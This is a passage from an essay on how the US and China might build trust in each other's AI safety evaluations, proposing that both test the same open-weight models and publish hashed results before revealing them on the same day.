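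In Bucknall and colleagues' scheme, two sides that exchange "best practices" are writing a protocol if the advice is already public, but cooperating on evaluations if they share their best elicitation methods. Exchanging public advice carries little risk but may teach neither side much. Sharing elicitation methods carries all the risks of cooperating on evaluations, so each side has the most reason to withhold the most useful advice.

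Accepting a rival state's results requires much more trust. If Beijing announced that a new closed model had passed its safety tests, Washington would have to rely on the testers' competence and honesty because it couldn't repeat their work. Chinese officials have the same problem with American system cards, although these do sometimes include unfavorable results.

The two governments could begin with models that both can already download. CAISI and a Chinese laboratory could each test DeepSeek V4 and one of OpenAI's open-weight models on the same tasks, publish hashes of their results, and then reveal the results on the same day. CAISI's cyber benchmark has 285 tasks, so chance could easily move a score by about 5 points. If CAISI got 32% and the Chinese laboratory got 34% on the same model, each would have evidence that the other could run the test competently. If the Chinese laboratory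 got 60% instead, they would have found a difference in elicitation that matters to both, and could look for it in their logs.

Such an exercise would resemble the 1988 experiment, with teams from both countries measuring one model from each. It would give away few secrets, since anyone can obtain the models. But it would leave out the closed American models, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic consider most dangerous. Beijing would still depend on what the companies and their chosen evaluators decide to publish about those models.
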